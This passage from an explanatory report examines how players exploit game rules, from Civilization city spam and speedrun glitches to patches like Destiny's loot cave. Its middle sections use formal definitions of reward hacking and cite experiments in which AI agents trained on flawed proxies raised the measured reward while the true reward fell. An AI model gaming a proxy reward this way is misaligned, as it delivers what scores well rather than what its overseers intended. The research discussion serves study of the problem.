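The game designer Raph Koster gives a more general explanation in *A Theory of Fun*, which Johnson quotes at the start of his column. Koster thinks the fun of a game lies in learning its patterns. Players want to succeed, so they try to make the game as predictable as they can, and once they do, they have nothing left to learn and get bored. In Koster's words, "fun is a process and routine is its destination". On this account, a player who covers the map with villages is doing what players always do, and the only problem is that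 the design lets the game become routine too soon.

This explains why a solved game becomes dull, but not why anyone would keep playing it. If players kept going only for fun, they would leave a wall in Morrowind after a minute, once they had learned everything they could from it. Those who stayed for hours must have wanted something else, probably to see the number rise.

### When the score takes over

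In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a theory of how numbers gain this kind of influence over people. The paper begins with a relative of Nguyen's who went on holiday with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. Of the three, only walking had a clear number, which the Fitbit supplied.

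Value capture, as he defines it, has three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with a simplified version of those values, often a number. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning about what to do. Using a number as a guide does not count. For example, someone who tracks steps for a few months and drops the target if they feel no healthier is still deciding for themselves whether to keep it.

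Nguyen also explains why people give in. Numbers are easy to understand, and people tend to trust what they understand easily. Clear goals are pleasant too, because they spare people from weighing one thing against another. In a game, players always know what to aim for and how well they are doing, and Nguyen thinks this rest from the "nauseating complexity of real-world values" is a large part of the appeal.

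A player who tries hard to win has not been captured by that goal, because they take it up for an evening in order to have a good time. Capture would begin if they kept playing to win after they had stopped enjoying it. The screen in Civilization shows production and research for every city, but not whether the player is bored.

Johnson's players fit the theory only in part. Nguyen describes a form he calls application capture, in which people describe their values as they always did but make each decision by the measure. An academic may sincerely care about truth and still judge every article by its citations. Similarly, a player may want to have fun and still decide every move by what it adds to production. But Nguyen's captured people can be wholehearted, as when the academic is pleased with the citations, whereas Johnson's players knew they were spoiling something they cared about. That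 sounds more like ordinary weakness of will, reinforced by a number that was always visible.

Competition can pressure players to min-max even when they don't enjoy it. Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. After a magazine began ranking the schools, administrators had to chase the rankings or lose donations and applicants, whatever they privately valued. Many students, by contrast, came to want the highest-ranked school. A Civilization player who rearranges citizens every turn to keep up with human opponents is in the administrators' position and may dislike doing it, but someone who does the same when playing alone isn't under that pressure.

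### Players who enjoy optimising

Some players enjoy optimising, and nothing above shows that it usually spoils a game. *Power Gamers Just Want to Have Fun?* (Taylor, 2003) reports on interviews with players of EverQuest, an online role-playing game, and observations of them. The power gamers planned their equipment down to the last point, studied each defeat to see what had gone wrong and often played two characters at once on two computers. Other players thought this was excessive or close to cheating, but the power gamers found it reasonable and enjoyable.

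They did not always enjoy playing. One man described a fourteen-hour session to reach level 50, and said he was going "snowblind" by the end. When asked whether he had enjoyed it, he said that he would still rather do that than other things, and that it would be fun when he got there. But Taylor also found power gamers who loved working out how the game's systems fitted together and wrote up their discoveries at length for others. Koster's theory fits these players well, because they enjoyed finding the best method as a puzzle. Carrying out the method afterwards is the dull part, and people evidently differ in how much of it they will put up with.

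It is hard to say how many players are like this. For *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs*, Yee (2005) surveyed about 3,000 players of four online role-playing games, asking 40 questions about what they enjoyed. Yee identified ten motives by finding questions whose answers tended to go together. One, "mechanics", covers an interest in the numbers behind the game and in having a character "as optimized as possible". *A Model of Player Motivations*, Yee's longer account of the survey, gives the example of calculating whether two one-handed swords do more damage than one two-handed sword. The ten motives fell into three broad groups: achievement (which includes mechanics), social life and immersion in the game's world.

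These results show that optimising is a distinct taste, but not how common it is, because Yee reports how the motives relate to one another and not what share of players hold each. The players also volunteered through websites for enthusiasts, who probably care more about such things than most players do. The survey is better evidence against the stereotype of the min-maxer who cares about nothing else. The correlations between the three groups were below 0.10, so a player's score on one is almost no help in predicting the others. Someone who loves optimising is about as likely as anyone else to love stories and role-playing. Still, the survey recorded only what players said they valued. A player affected by application capture would give the same answers as before, so a questionnaire could easily miss it.

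Yee also studied players whose gaming had become a problem in their lives. According to *Motivations*, the wish to escape real-life troubles and the wish to advance in the game both predicted such problems, but the wish to escape predicted them better. Yee concludes that the troubles are the main cause and the game's mechanics a lesser one, though a statistical association in a survey can't establish this. Players can also spoil a game without having such a problem. The evidence that optimising itself spoils players' fun is mostly anecdotal. The PSU Vanguard, a student newspaper, quotes one player who wrote online that min-maxing "is ruining every game I play", though the article itself argues that min-maxing can make role-playing better.

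Another reader of Johnson's column used the many-cities strategy in Alpha Centauri to avoid tedium. This player managed four or five good cities and ignored more than 200 others, which still brought in a little research and income. The strategy was a nightmare only for people who wanted to get everything they could from each city.

### Goodhart's law and the hackable proxy

The number of tiles an empire works is normally a fair sign of how well it is doing, but not when players found cities merely to raise that number. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Similarly, a low acceptance rate can indicate that a university is sought after, but some universities have rejected their best-qualified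 applicants, who would probably have gone elsewhere, to look more selective.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into the formal definition of a hackable reward mentioned earlier, under which some change of policy raises the measured reward but lowers the true one. They call the measured reward a proxy. Write J₁(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect and J₂(π) for its total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

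J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In Civilization, let the proxy be the number of tiles worked and the true reward be the player's enjoyment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose, using invented enjoyment scores, that five large cities work 105 tiles and give an enjoyment of 8, while fifty small ones work 150 tiles and give 3. Switching from five cities to fifty raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the two form a hackable pair. If both plans gave an enjoyment of 8, the pair would not be hackable, at least with only these two plans to choose from, because the definition allows ties. The definition also ignores the size of the loss, so scores of 8 and 7.9 would also make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a more forgiving version could disregard differences below some threshold.

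A proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy is unhackable because no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

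Small differences in value can also matter. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room, but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so a robot that counts rooms never prefers the less valuable option. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the robot will still choose the attic and bedroom. As a rough rule, leaving out details is safe if together they matter less than any single thing that remains.

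### How rarely a proxy is safe

These examples allow only a few policies, since the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in behaviour, every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. But when all policies are available, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is the same for every policy, and so gives no guidance, or both rank all policies in the same order.

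The cities show why chance matters so much. Suppose another player, who likes a big empire, has enjoyment scores of 3 for five cities, 7 for ten and 8 for fifty. The tiles worked are 105, 110 and 150, so the three plans fall in the same order by proxy and by enjoyment, and the pair is unhackable. If the player can also toss a coin before the game and build five cities on heads and fifty on tails, that plan yields an average of 127.5 tiles and an enjoyment of 5.5. Switching from ten cities to the coin toss gains 17.5 tiles but loses 1.5 points of enjoyment, so the pair becomes hackable.

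Ten cities are one-ninth of the way from the bottom to the top in tiles but four-fifths of the way in enjoyment, so any weighted coin that gives fifty cities a chance between those two fractions has the same effect. The only way to avoid this is for every plan to have the same relative position on both scales, and then the proxy is just the true reward in different units. Skalse and colleagues use essentially this argument for policies that can begin with a random choice. They need a longer argument for policies that depend only on the current situation, but they reach the same result. Considering only the policies that come close to the best possible score does not help either.

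The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Skalse and colleagues use a definition they call "arguably too strict". A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely anyone is to find them. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward counts against the proxy too. For example, a robot that learned to wash dishes could in principle have solved climate change instead, but it was unlikely to find that policy during training. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily be hacked in practice. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed proxies in several environments, and reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

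### Comparing with ordinary play

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that a definition under which practically every proxy fails can't distinguish a reasonable proxy from a hopeless one. They start from the idea that a designer has some normal range of behaviour in mind and picks a proxy that works within it. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow because, when people drive as they usually do, higher speeds go with shorter journey times.

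Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, which represents normal behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, a language model trained from human preferences, and a small grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first. When they trained an agent on the proxy without restraint, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level.

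*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It allows a proxy that leads to a mediocre result, as long as the result is no worse than that of normal behaviour. It also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ greatly in situations that normal behaviour seldom reaches, which is where players tend to find exploits. Few people would run into a wall for hours unless they knew about the Athletics skill, so the designers of Morrowind could have watched a lot of ordinary play without noticing the flaw in their rule.

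For Civilization, the base policy could be the way people play before they learn about the many-cities strategy. If the strategy lowers a player's enjoyment from 8 to 3, that player has hacked their own proxy. If a power gamer's enjoyment stays at 8 or rises, building the same fifty cities is not a hack. This seems right, but it depends on a fair comparison. People usually play a game before they learn its exploits, and if Koster is correct, some of their early enjoyment came from having everything still to learn and would have faded anyway. A better comparison would be with players who have spent as many hours on the game but have never heard of the strategy.

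## How speedrunners find and use unintended routes

Designers who watch ordinary play can miss flaws that appear only in unusual situations. Speedrunners look for those situations and document their findings in enough detail that an outsider can follow a discovery from the first accident to the finished route.

### Timing, categories and routes

Speedrunners usually play alone, record the attempt and submit the video to a leaderboard, most often on speedrun.com. In real-time attack, the usual form of speedrunning, a person plays the whole game while a timer runs between two agreed points. Each game's players choose its rules, often by poll, and speedrun.com adds a few of its own, according to *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021).

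Besides any% and glitchless, many games have a 100% category, in which runners must complete every objective. If the game displays a completion percentage, runners normally use that. Otherwise, they have to agree on a list of objectives. Categories can also be combined. Ocarina of Time, for example, has leaderboards for any%, 100%, and glitchless versions of both.

Small differences between editions of a game can affect how long a run takes. Hemmingsen notes that runners of role-playing games often play in Japanese or Chinese, even if they can't read the language, because the text uses fewer characters and scrolls past sooner.

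Before an attempt, a runner plans a route, which is the order in which to visit places, collect items and trigger events. In the Mega Man games, players can clear the stages in almost any order, and each stage gives them a weapon that may speed up other stages. Suppose stages A and B take three minutes each, the weapon from A saves 40 seconds in B, and the weapon from B saves 10 seconds in A. Playing A first takes 5 minutes 20 seconds, which is 30 seconds faster than playing B first. With eight stages there are 40,320 possible orders. Groß and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best order is computationally hard in general, even under favourable assumptions.

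Programs have occasionally helped speedrunners find routes. One runner of the racing game TrackMania treated the order of a track's checkpoints as a travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest tour of a set of places. He had to test-drive the computed routes because some were impractical, but the work led to better leaderboard times.

Most attempts fail. If a run needs 20 difficult tricks and the player lands each one nine times in ten, only about one attempt in eight contains no mistake. Runners reset the game when they have lost too much time. To practise a hard trick without replaying the whole game for each try, they use save states, which are stored copies of the game at one exact moment. Motherboard's *the 33 year quest for the perfect run of super mario bros* describes Kosmic, a former record holder, spending about half an hour on the hardest tricks before each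 session, on top of hours of practice with save states.

Save states also make tool-assisted speedruns possible. Their makers write the inputs frame by frame in an emulator, a program that imitates a console, and go back whenever a choice turns out badly. A machine then replays the finished list of inputs. Leaderboards keep these runs apart from human ones, but human runners use them to see what is possible. Nintendo released Super Mario Bros. in 1985 for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), which shows about 60 frames a second, so one frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. On Halloween 2026 a runner called Niftski finished the game in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) reports that this any% record is two frames slower than the best tool-assisted time.

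### From an accident to a usable trick

A new route often begins with something nobody can explain. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how glitch hunters, players who specialise in finding glitches, try to recreate isolated reports. In one, a Super Mario 64 runner completed a level helped by what players believe was a cosmic ray flipping a single bit in the console's memory. Other searches begin with a suspicion. Players of The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a magical barrier early. Somebody eventually did it by accident, but repeating it took years more.

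Once players can reproduce an effect, they try to find its cause by examining the game's memory or reverse-engineering its code. Knowing the cause helps them guess where else the same fault might occur and what they could do with it. They can then build a tool-assisted demonstration to check whether the trick saves time when performed perfectly. After that, they look for a setup, a series of steps that a person can carry out reliably with an ordinary controller, before adding the trick to a route.

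In 2025 a fault in The Lost Levels, the 1986 sequel to Super Mario Bros., went through all these stages within weeks. On 13 March a casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick was playing the last level, 8-4, on a Nintendo Switch when the game crashed. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*, the player posted a video of the crash on Twitter, and speedrunners didn't notice it for about two weeks. On 28 March a player called Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash in an emulator and worked out the cause. By 1 April, players had submitted a complete tool-assisted run that used the fault to jump to the ending.

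This run needed more precision than people could manage, so three players, including Niftski, devised a version that a person could perform. Niftski did it first in the last level alone and then in a full run. According to *Mario's Next ACE*, in the speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, the trick took more than 12 seconds off his previous record, in a game that the best players already finished in under eight minutes.

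### How a crash became an ending

The trick is an example of arbitrary code execution, which means making a game run the player's own instructions through ordinary inputs. It is possible because a console stores both instructions and other data as numbers. If a fault sends the processor to the wrong place in memory, it will run the numbers stored there as if they were part of the program.

alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025), in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*, explain the fault in notes to their tool-assisted run. The program has six slots for moving objects such as enemies, and a free slot contains the number 0. Most objects need one slot, but a long firebar, a rotating rod of flame, needs two. If only one is free, the program puts the first half of the firebar there and searches for another 0. It doesn't stop at the sixth slot. It goes on through memory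 and writes to the first 0 it comes to.

The first time this happens, the program overwrites an unused number just beyond the slots, and the player sees no effect. The second time, the search continues into a list of the type of object in each slot. The green Koopa, a turtle, is type 0 on that list, so the program treats its entry as free space and changes it to 132. No object of type 132 exists, so when the program looks up its instructions, it reads past the end of another list and gets an unintended address. This address is just before the memory where the game stores which buttons the two players are pressing.

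An NES controller has eight buttons, each pressed or not, so any combination corresponds to a number from 0 to 255. In the 2025 run, the processor reached the numbers from the two controllers and executed them as an instruction to jump to an address stored elsewhere in memory, where the game kept the horizontal positions of two fireballs thrown by Mario. With the fireballs at positions 129 and 170, that address was inside the routine that normally runs when the player wins by touching the axe at the end of the final castle, so the ending began.

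### A year on the original game

Super Mario Bros. contains the same fault, but alexyweb and colleagues reported in April 2025 that none of its levels let a player use it. threecreepio, who had devised the method for The Lost Levels, believed the same but decided to check. The search focused on the version for the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive that Nintendo sold in Japan. On a cartridge, one of the instructions involved would probably freeze the game.

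The disk version also has an unusual Minus World, a glitched level that players reach by slipping through a wall and entering a pipe too early. There the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies, so the level includes many copies of Bowser, the game's main villain, who takes up two slots like a firebar. From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the level would produce, repeatedly giving up and coming back. Every attempt failed because it needed one more enemy in the right place. A Goomba, a small walking enemy, would have been enough if it had walked right instead of left.

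At the end of the year, threecreepio asked other players for help. While going over the failures with Kosmic, threecreepio realised that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once a player has finished the game, and that a Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands. A player who had already finished the game could therefore lead the beetle to Bowser and fill the last slot.

This triggered the fault, but there was no green Koopa in the level, so the program's stray number overwrote the one that records whether Mario is walking, jumping or climbing. This sent the processor for instructions to the registers through which the program and the graphics chip exchange data. Their contents change constantly as the chip draws the picture, and threecreepio doubted that anyone could control them. But another player, OnehundredthCoin, had recently studied one of these registers while writing accuracy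 tests for emulators. He worked out that when the processor read it, the register would usually return the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid. By luring the squid up or down, the player could choose one instruction for the processor to carry out.

OnehundredthCoin ran all 256 possible values and found about 20 that might be useful, and threecreepio checked what each would do to the game. None worked until Simplistic6502 pointed out that playing as Luigi, Mario's brother, would shift some of the changes by one place in memory. One of them now fell in the instructions for power-ups, the items that give Mario new abilities. The disk version copies its program into rewritable memory, so the change remained after a reset. The player could then start level 3-1 and hit a block. Once a mushroom rose out of it, the processor would jump to a place close to the controller inputs. From there, 12 frames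 of button presses were enough to start the ending.

The team replayed the run successfully on a real console at least three times, but it doesn't work every time. The processor and the graphics chip are timed separately, and when the console is switched on, their timing lines up at random in one of four ways, one of which produces the wrong number. Results also vary between consoles, and those with early versions of the graphics chip can't return the number at all. Players could already run their own code in the cartridge version, but only by swapping cartridges while the console was on.

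News of the discovery spread in April 2026, but the discovery did not produce a faster run, because the preparation takes too long. In The Lost Levels, the fault occurs in a level that every runner has to reach anyway, but in Super Mario Bros. the player has to visit the Minus World, finish the game once, play on in the harder second quest, crash the game and reset it. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives the quickest such route as 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 21 seconds slower than the current any% record.

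### Why players open a new category

Other glitches have had much larger effects. Changelog's *Reprogramming a game by playing it (an unbelievable Super Mario 3 speedrun)* describes a runner called Zikubi who finished Super Mario Bros. 3 in just over three minutes, beating the record by about eight. Part of his run looks like aimless wandering because he was arranging the game's memory. Glitches also cut the record for Grand Theft Auto: Vice City from about 53 minutes to 12, and for Ocarina of Time from 46 minutes to 21.

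After a discovery like this, anyone who wants the any% record has to use the glitch, and the run may lose most of what its players had practised. The Gold Split reports that some runners regard arbitrary code execution as the Holy Grail of speedrunning, while others would rather keep it off the leaderboards. A new category can satisfy both groups by letting those who prefer the old route keep competing with one another while others use the new one. Hemmingsen compares this with swimming, where freestyle is the fastest event but butterfly swimmers still have their own records. He writes that communities typically add a category only when it would require a very different route or different skills.

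The amount of time a route saves doesn't settle whether it should have its own category. In 2025, TASVideos, a website that publishes tool-assisted runs, had to decide whether a new run of The Lost Levels should replace the old record or stand beside it. The run jumped to the ending but skipped only part of the last level, while earlier runs on the site that jumped to the ending had usually skipped far more. The judge, feos, at first meant to let it replace the record, but changed his mind after other members and staff disagreed. Nobody could say how large a saving would be enough to justify a separate category. He concluded that a run that skips straight to the ending is a different kind of run, however little time it saves. The two categories were still separate in February 2026, when *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) beat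 the best tool-assisted any% run by 19.25 seconds.

The drawback of new categories is that they divide the players. Hemmingsen observes that most games on speedrun.com have only one or two active runners, and a record means less when nobody else is trying to beat it. A popular game like Super Mario Bros. can support several leaderboards much more easily. Communities also ban individual glitches, but usually within one category, so the glitch remains legal in another.

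### What kinds of mistakes they find

Forward and colleagues asked whether these glitches resemble faults in other software. They took 237 glitches in four games from 1985 to 1996 from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia. They matched each glitch to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of programming weaknesses that security specialists use, and sorted the weaknesses into broader groups.

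| Group of weaknesses | Super Mario Bros. | Super Mario Bros. 3 | Super Mario World | Super Mario 64 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and leftover state | 9 | 22 | 14 | 62 | 107 |
| Unusual conditions handled badly | 4 | 11 | 6 | 25 | 46 |
| Unchecked numbers and memory limits | 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| Flawed logic | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| Badly placed boundaries in a level | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
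| Misuse of another routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

An example of the largest group is a race in Super Mario 64 against a turtle called Koopa the Quick. The race begins when Mario comes near, but if he is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands. A player can fire Mario from one cannon to the next so that he first lands at the finish and wins in zero seconds. An example of unchecked numbers is in Super Mario Bros., where a player who has 128 lives and loses one gets a "game over".

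Half of the glitches in Super Mario Bros. come from unchecked numbers and memory limits, compared with 5 per cent in Super Mario 64. Forward and colleagues suggest that the share fell because Nintendo's programmers gained experience and better tools. The code also grew from about 8,000 lines to over 600,000, which left far more room for faults in timing and state.

About a quarter of the glitches (58) did not fit any class in the catalogue, so Forward and colleagues defined seven new ones. One covers games that run out of room for objects, which can make enemies invisible. Another, "correct but surprising behavior", covers cases where the program does roughly what it should, such as letting the player collect unlimited coins from a source that keeps producing them. As this report uses the terms, that is closer to an exploit than a glitch, though players list it as a glitch.

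Forward and colleagues think games are especially prone to odd behaviour because their makers prefer them to keep running after a strange input. Other software can refuse the input or shut down, but a crash in a game would lose the player's progress. Sometimes the game's attempt to correct a problem causes the odd behaviour. When Mario ends up inside a wall in Super Mario Bros., the game pushes him backwards until he is out. If he turns round just before he enters, it pushes him through to the far side.

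The counts are less exact than they look in the table. A wiki lists only the glitches that fans chose to record, and fans have studied some games more closely than others. Forward and colleagues also inferred the cause of each glitch from what happens on the screen, without reading the games' code. They reproduced nearly all the glitches in the three older games but said they lacked the skill to do so in Super Mario 64, which had almost half of the glitches counted.

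### What the records show about the search

If runners only repeated the same attempt and waited for luck, new records would soon become rare. A record in the best 10 per cent of possible attempts takes about 10 tries to beat. The new record will then be in about the best 5 per cent, so the next takes about 20. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that under these conditions the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. But in real speedruns, they found that the gaps between records stay roughly constant or lengthen slowly. This fits the idea that runners keep learning and finding new routes, although a growing number of attempts could produce the same pattern.

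Their main subject is the size of each improvement. They collected 1,731 records from 25 categories, taking every category with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com. Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the successive record times in one category. The curve they fitted is

log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) ≈ A × t^β,

where A sets the size of the first improvement and β sets how quickly later ones shrink. On average A was about 0.083 and β about −0.93. For a run that lasts an hour, the first improvement would typically save almost 5 minutes, the tenth about 35 seconds and the fortieth about 10 seconds. Individual improvements vary widely around this. About 95 per cent should lie within a factor of seven or so of the typical size, so the fortieth could save anything from just over a second to more than a minute.

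The curve predicts new records only a little better than assuming that nothing will change. After Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category, its average error for later improvements was 0.59 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent for a forecast of no improvement. A few large jumps caused much of the error, and none of the methods they tried predicted them. In some categories, slow progress also suddenly became fast, but this happened too rarely to model. Major new glitches are the obvious explanation, but Erdil and Sevilla did not check whether these changes coincided with discoveries.

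Erdil and Sevilla also collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. They fitted a similar curve to the 254 benchmarks with at least four results, leaving out the last improvement on each. Here β was about −0.5, so improvements shrank more slowly than in speedruns. They concluded that the benchmarks were still far from their limits and that sudden large gains were unlikely but possible. The comparison is loose because they measured speedruns by ratios of times and benchmarks by a transformation of error rates. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, too few to show whether this kind of curve was right. The data also end in November 2021.

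### What the search is like

The Super Mario Bros. discovery depended on a casual player's crash, threecreepio's knowledge of the program, OnehundredthCoin's work on emulators and Simplistic6502's remark about Luigi. Players publish what they learn, so an idea can become useful years later. In 2018, HappyLee found a way through a wall in The Lost Levels, but it was exactly as fast as the existing route. Eight years later, it became part of the new tool-assisted run.

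Rivals also help one another compete. *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) describes LeKukie, a Brazilian runner who began in 2019 on a PlayStation 2 with an unresponsive controller because he couldn't afford an NES. He later got one and set a record in The Lost Levels, but lost the record when Brazilian consoles turned out to run slightly slower than others. Other runners then gave him a standard console and recording equipment. In May 2026 he played Super Mario Bros. perfectly up to the last level, where he fell into lava, and a few days later he set a world record.

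Attempts of this kind are stressful. Niftski set his Halloween record dressed as Mario, after supporters donated $1,000 for him to do an impression of the character all evening. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record he's been chasing* reports that he begged for the run to fail because he didn't want to break the record in that voice. Afterwards he said the act had kept him from feeling nervous.

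Searching for a trick also teaches players in detail why it works. The boat in CoastRunners reached its lagoon by trial and error, and it could be trained without any explanation of why circling earned points. In Super Mario Bros., threecreepio knew which objects had to be in which slots months before anyone could put them there. This kind of knowledge can also mislead players, since everyone involved had good reasons to think the trick was impossible.

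Some players value solving the problem more than saving time. Kosmic told Polygon that the discovery was mostly about "the achievement of making it possible and solving it" (quoted in Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*). The team spent a year on a route slower than the ordinary one. Training that rewarded only a fast finish would have steered an AI agent away from it.

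## How developers patch games, and what players do next

Speedrunners who dislike a new glitch can put runs that use it in a separate category. Developers can go further by patching the game, changing its program or rules after release. A patch may stop one strategy without fixing the flaw that allowed it, and players can then look for another way to exploit that flaw.

### Changing what a strategy pays

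The designers of Civilization IV made each city's maintenance charge rise with the total number of cities, to stop players from covering the map with small cities. Soren Johnson writes in his column for Game Developer that building too many cities too early would then cripple a player's economy, which ended the strategy "at long last".

For a charge on cities to limit expansion, it has to rise with the number of cities. Suppose, with invented figures, that each city earns 10 gold a turn. If each also costs a flat 4 gold, every new city adds 6, and the player should build as many as possible. But if each city costs half a gold for every city in the empire, k cities bring in 10k − 0.5k² gold. Five cities then earn 37.5 gold, ten earn 50 and twenty earn nothing. The player can still found an eleventh city, but it would reduce the total from 50 gold to 49.5.

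The designers dealt with wasted research differently. In Civilization III, an empire producing 21 units of research a turn wasted 5 units on every technology that cost 100, unless the player cut research on the last turn. Civilization IV puts those 5 units towards the next technology, so players have no reason to adjust their research every few turns. Over 100 turns, a player who never adjusts it gets 21 technologies costing 100 each, compared with 20 in Civilization III. The designers made the same change for food and production.

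Carrying research over is probably the better kind of repair where it is possible, because the designers don't have to work out the right price, as they do when they use a maintenance charge to make an unwanted strategy expensive.

### Leaving the choice to players

Some players save the game before a battle and reload it if they lose. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, a player willing to try ten times will win about 94 per cent of the time, so the odds become almost meaningless. Johnson writes that reloading could also slow Civilization III to a crawl.

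To stop players from reloading until they won a battle, the designers stored the random seed in the saved game. A game usually gets its random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the number the formula starts from, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A lost battle then came out the same way however often the player reloaded.

Some players were glad to be rid of the temptation. Many others were frustrated at losing an old trick, and some were angry because they thought the game was cheating. The odds on the first attempt had not changed, but players were used to getting a fresh chance each time, and losing an identical battle again and again made the game look rigged. One reader of the column suggested that players were also angry because the result was already fixed, but hidden from them, when they chose to attack.

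The designers then made the saved seed an option that players could turn off at the start of a game. Johnson concludes that a designer "can't go wrong" by giving players control. One reader objected that an option asks people to decide about something they may not understand. Johnson agreed and said this was why he had put it on an advanced settings screen. Another reader noted that people playing together may want different rules.

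A third reader thought that designers should ask why players reload. In some role-playing games, a character permanently gains a random amount of health at each new level, perhaps 1 to 10 points, so a player who rolls a 1 has a strong reason to reload. Raising the lowest possible roll would weaken that reason without taking anything away from the player.

Designers can also leave an exploit alone. Johnson gives the example of the endless supply of lives in Super Mario Bros., which the developers included deliberately. He suggests asking whether a trick crowds out other ways of playing or adds a new one, and whether it leads to endless repetition or quickly helps a struggling player. He writes that finding a hole in a design can be fun in itself, as long as it doesn't ruin the game for the player or opponents.

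### Destiny's loot cave

The studio Bungie released Destiny, an online shooter, on 9 September 2014. Enemies in the game sometimes drop engrams, coloured crystals that players turn into equipment. Players soon found a cave where new enemies appeared every six seconds. Groups of them lined up outside and fired into it for hours, stopping only to run in and collect the loot.

In notes published about two weeks after release, Bungie (2014) called the experience of a cave run "amazing" and admired how quickly players had organised it. But it added that "shooting at a black hole for hours on end isn't our dream". It raised the delay between waves from 6 seconds to 40, which cut the waves per hour from 600 to 90. It made the same change in four other areas, where the delay had been 10 or 20 seconds. It also promised more engrams for completing activities, so that playing as intended would be more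 rewarding.

Players found a replacement for the *Destiny* loot cave within a day. Futter (2014) notes in *Another Destiny Magic Treasure Cave Has Been Discovered* that it was actually a door that enemies poured out of. According to TechRaptor's *New Loot Cave Discovered in Destiny* (2014), the YouTube channel PS4Trophies, which publicised the door, claimed that enemies appeared there every six seconds and dropped as much loot as in the old cave.

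In October Bungie patched the game again. The Christian Post's *Bungie Closes Down Destiny Loot Cave and Inserts an Easter Egg* reports that this patch apparently closed another farming spot, and that players had already found a new one. Bungie left a pile of remains in the original cave. Players who disturbed them got the message "A million deaths are not enough for Master Rahool", a reference to the character who decodes engrams.

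Bungie had made enemies return more slowly in the places on its list. But players earned engrams for kills anywhere, so they could use any other spot where enemies returned quickly. Reducing the reward after each kill in the same place, a rule closer to the one in Civilization IV, would have covered spots that nobody had found yet. It would also have penalised players who had an ordinary reason to stay and fight, so Bungie may have been right to start with the list.

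### Leaving it to a referee

In the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons, a game master called the Dungeon Master decides how the rules apply. The 2024 *Dungeon Master's Guide* includes advice on dealing with exploits, in a chapter published online as D&D Beyond's *The Basics*. The chapter accepts that looking for the best combination of rules "is part of the game", unless doing so spoils other people's fun.

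One of its examples is a trick that players call the peasant railgun. A character can prepare an action and carry it out when some event occurs. PC Gamer's *D&D's 2024 Dungeon Master's Guide has finally had it* explains that players line up a thousand peasants, each prepared to pass a spear to the next. The spear travels the whole line in one round of combat, which lasts six seconds. If the peasants stand five feet apart, its average speed is about 570 miles an hour.

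The guide's answer is that "Rules Aren't Physics". The rules exist to make heroic action possible, not to describe how fast objects can move. Hemmingsen sees video games the opposite way, with the code acting as the physics. The spear would fly in a video game if the program allowed it, whereas at the table the Dungeon Master has to agree before anything happens.

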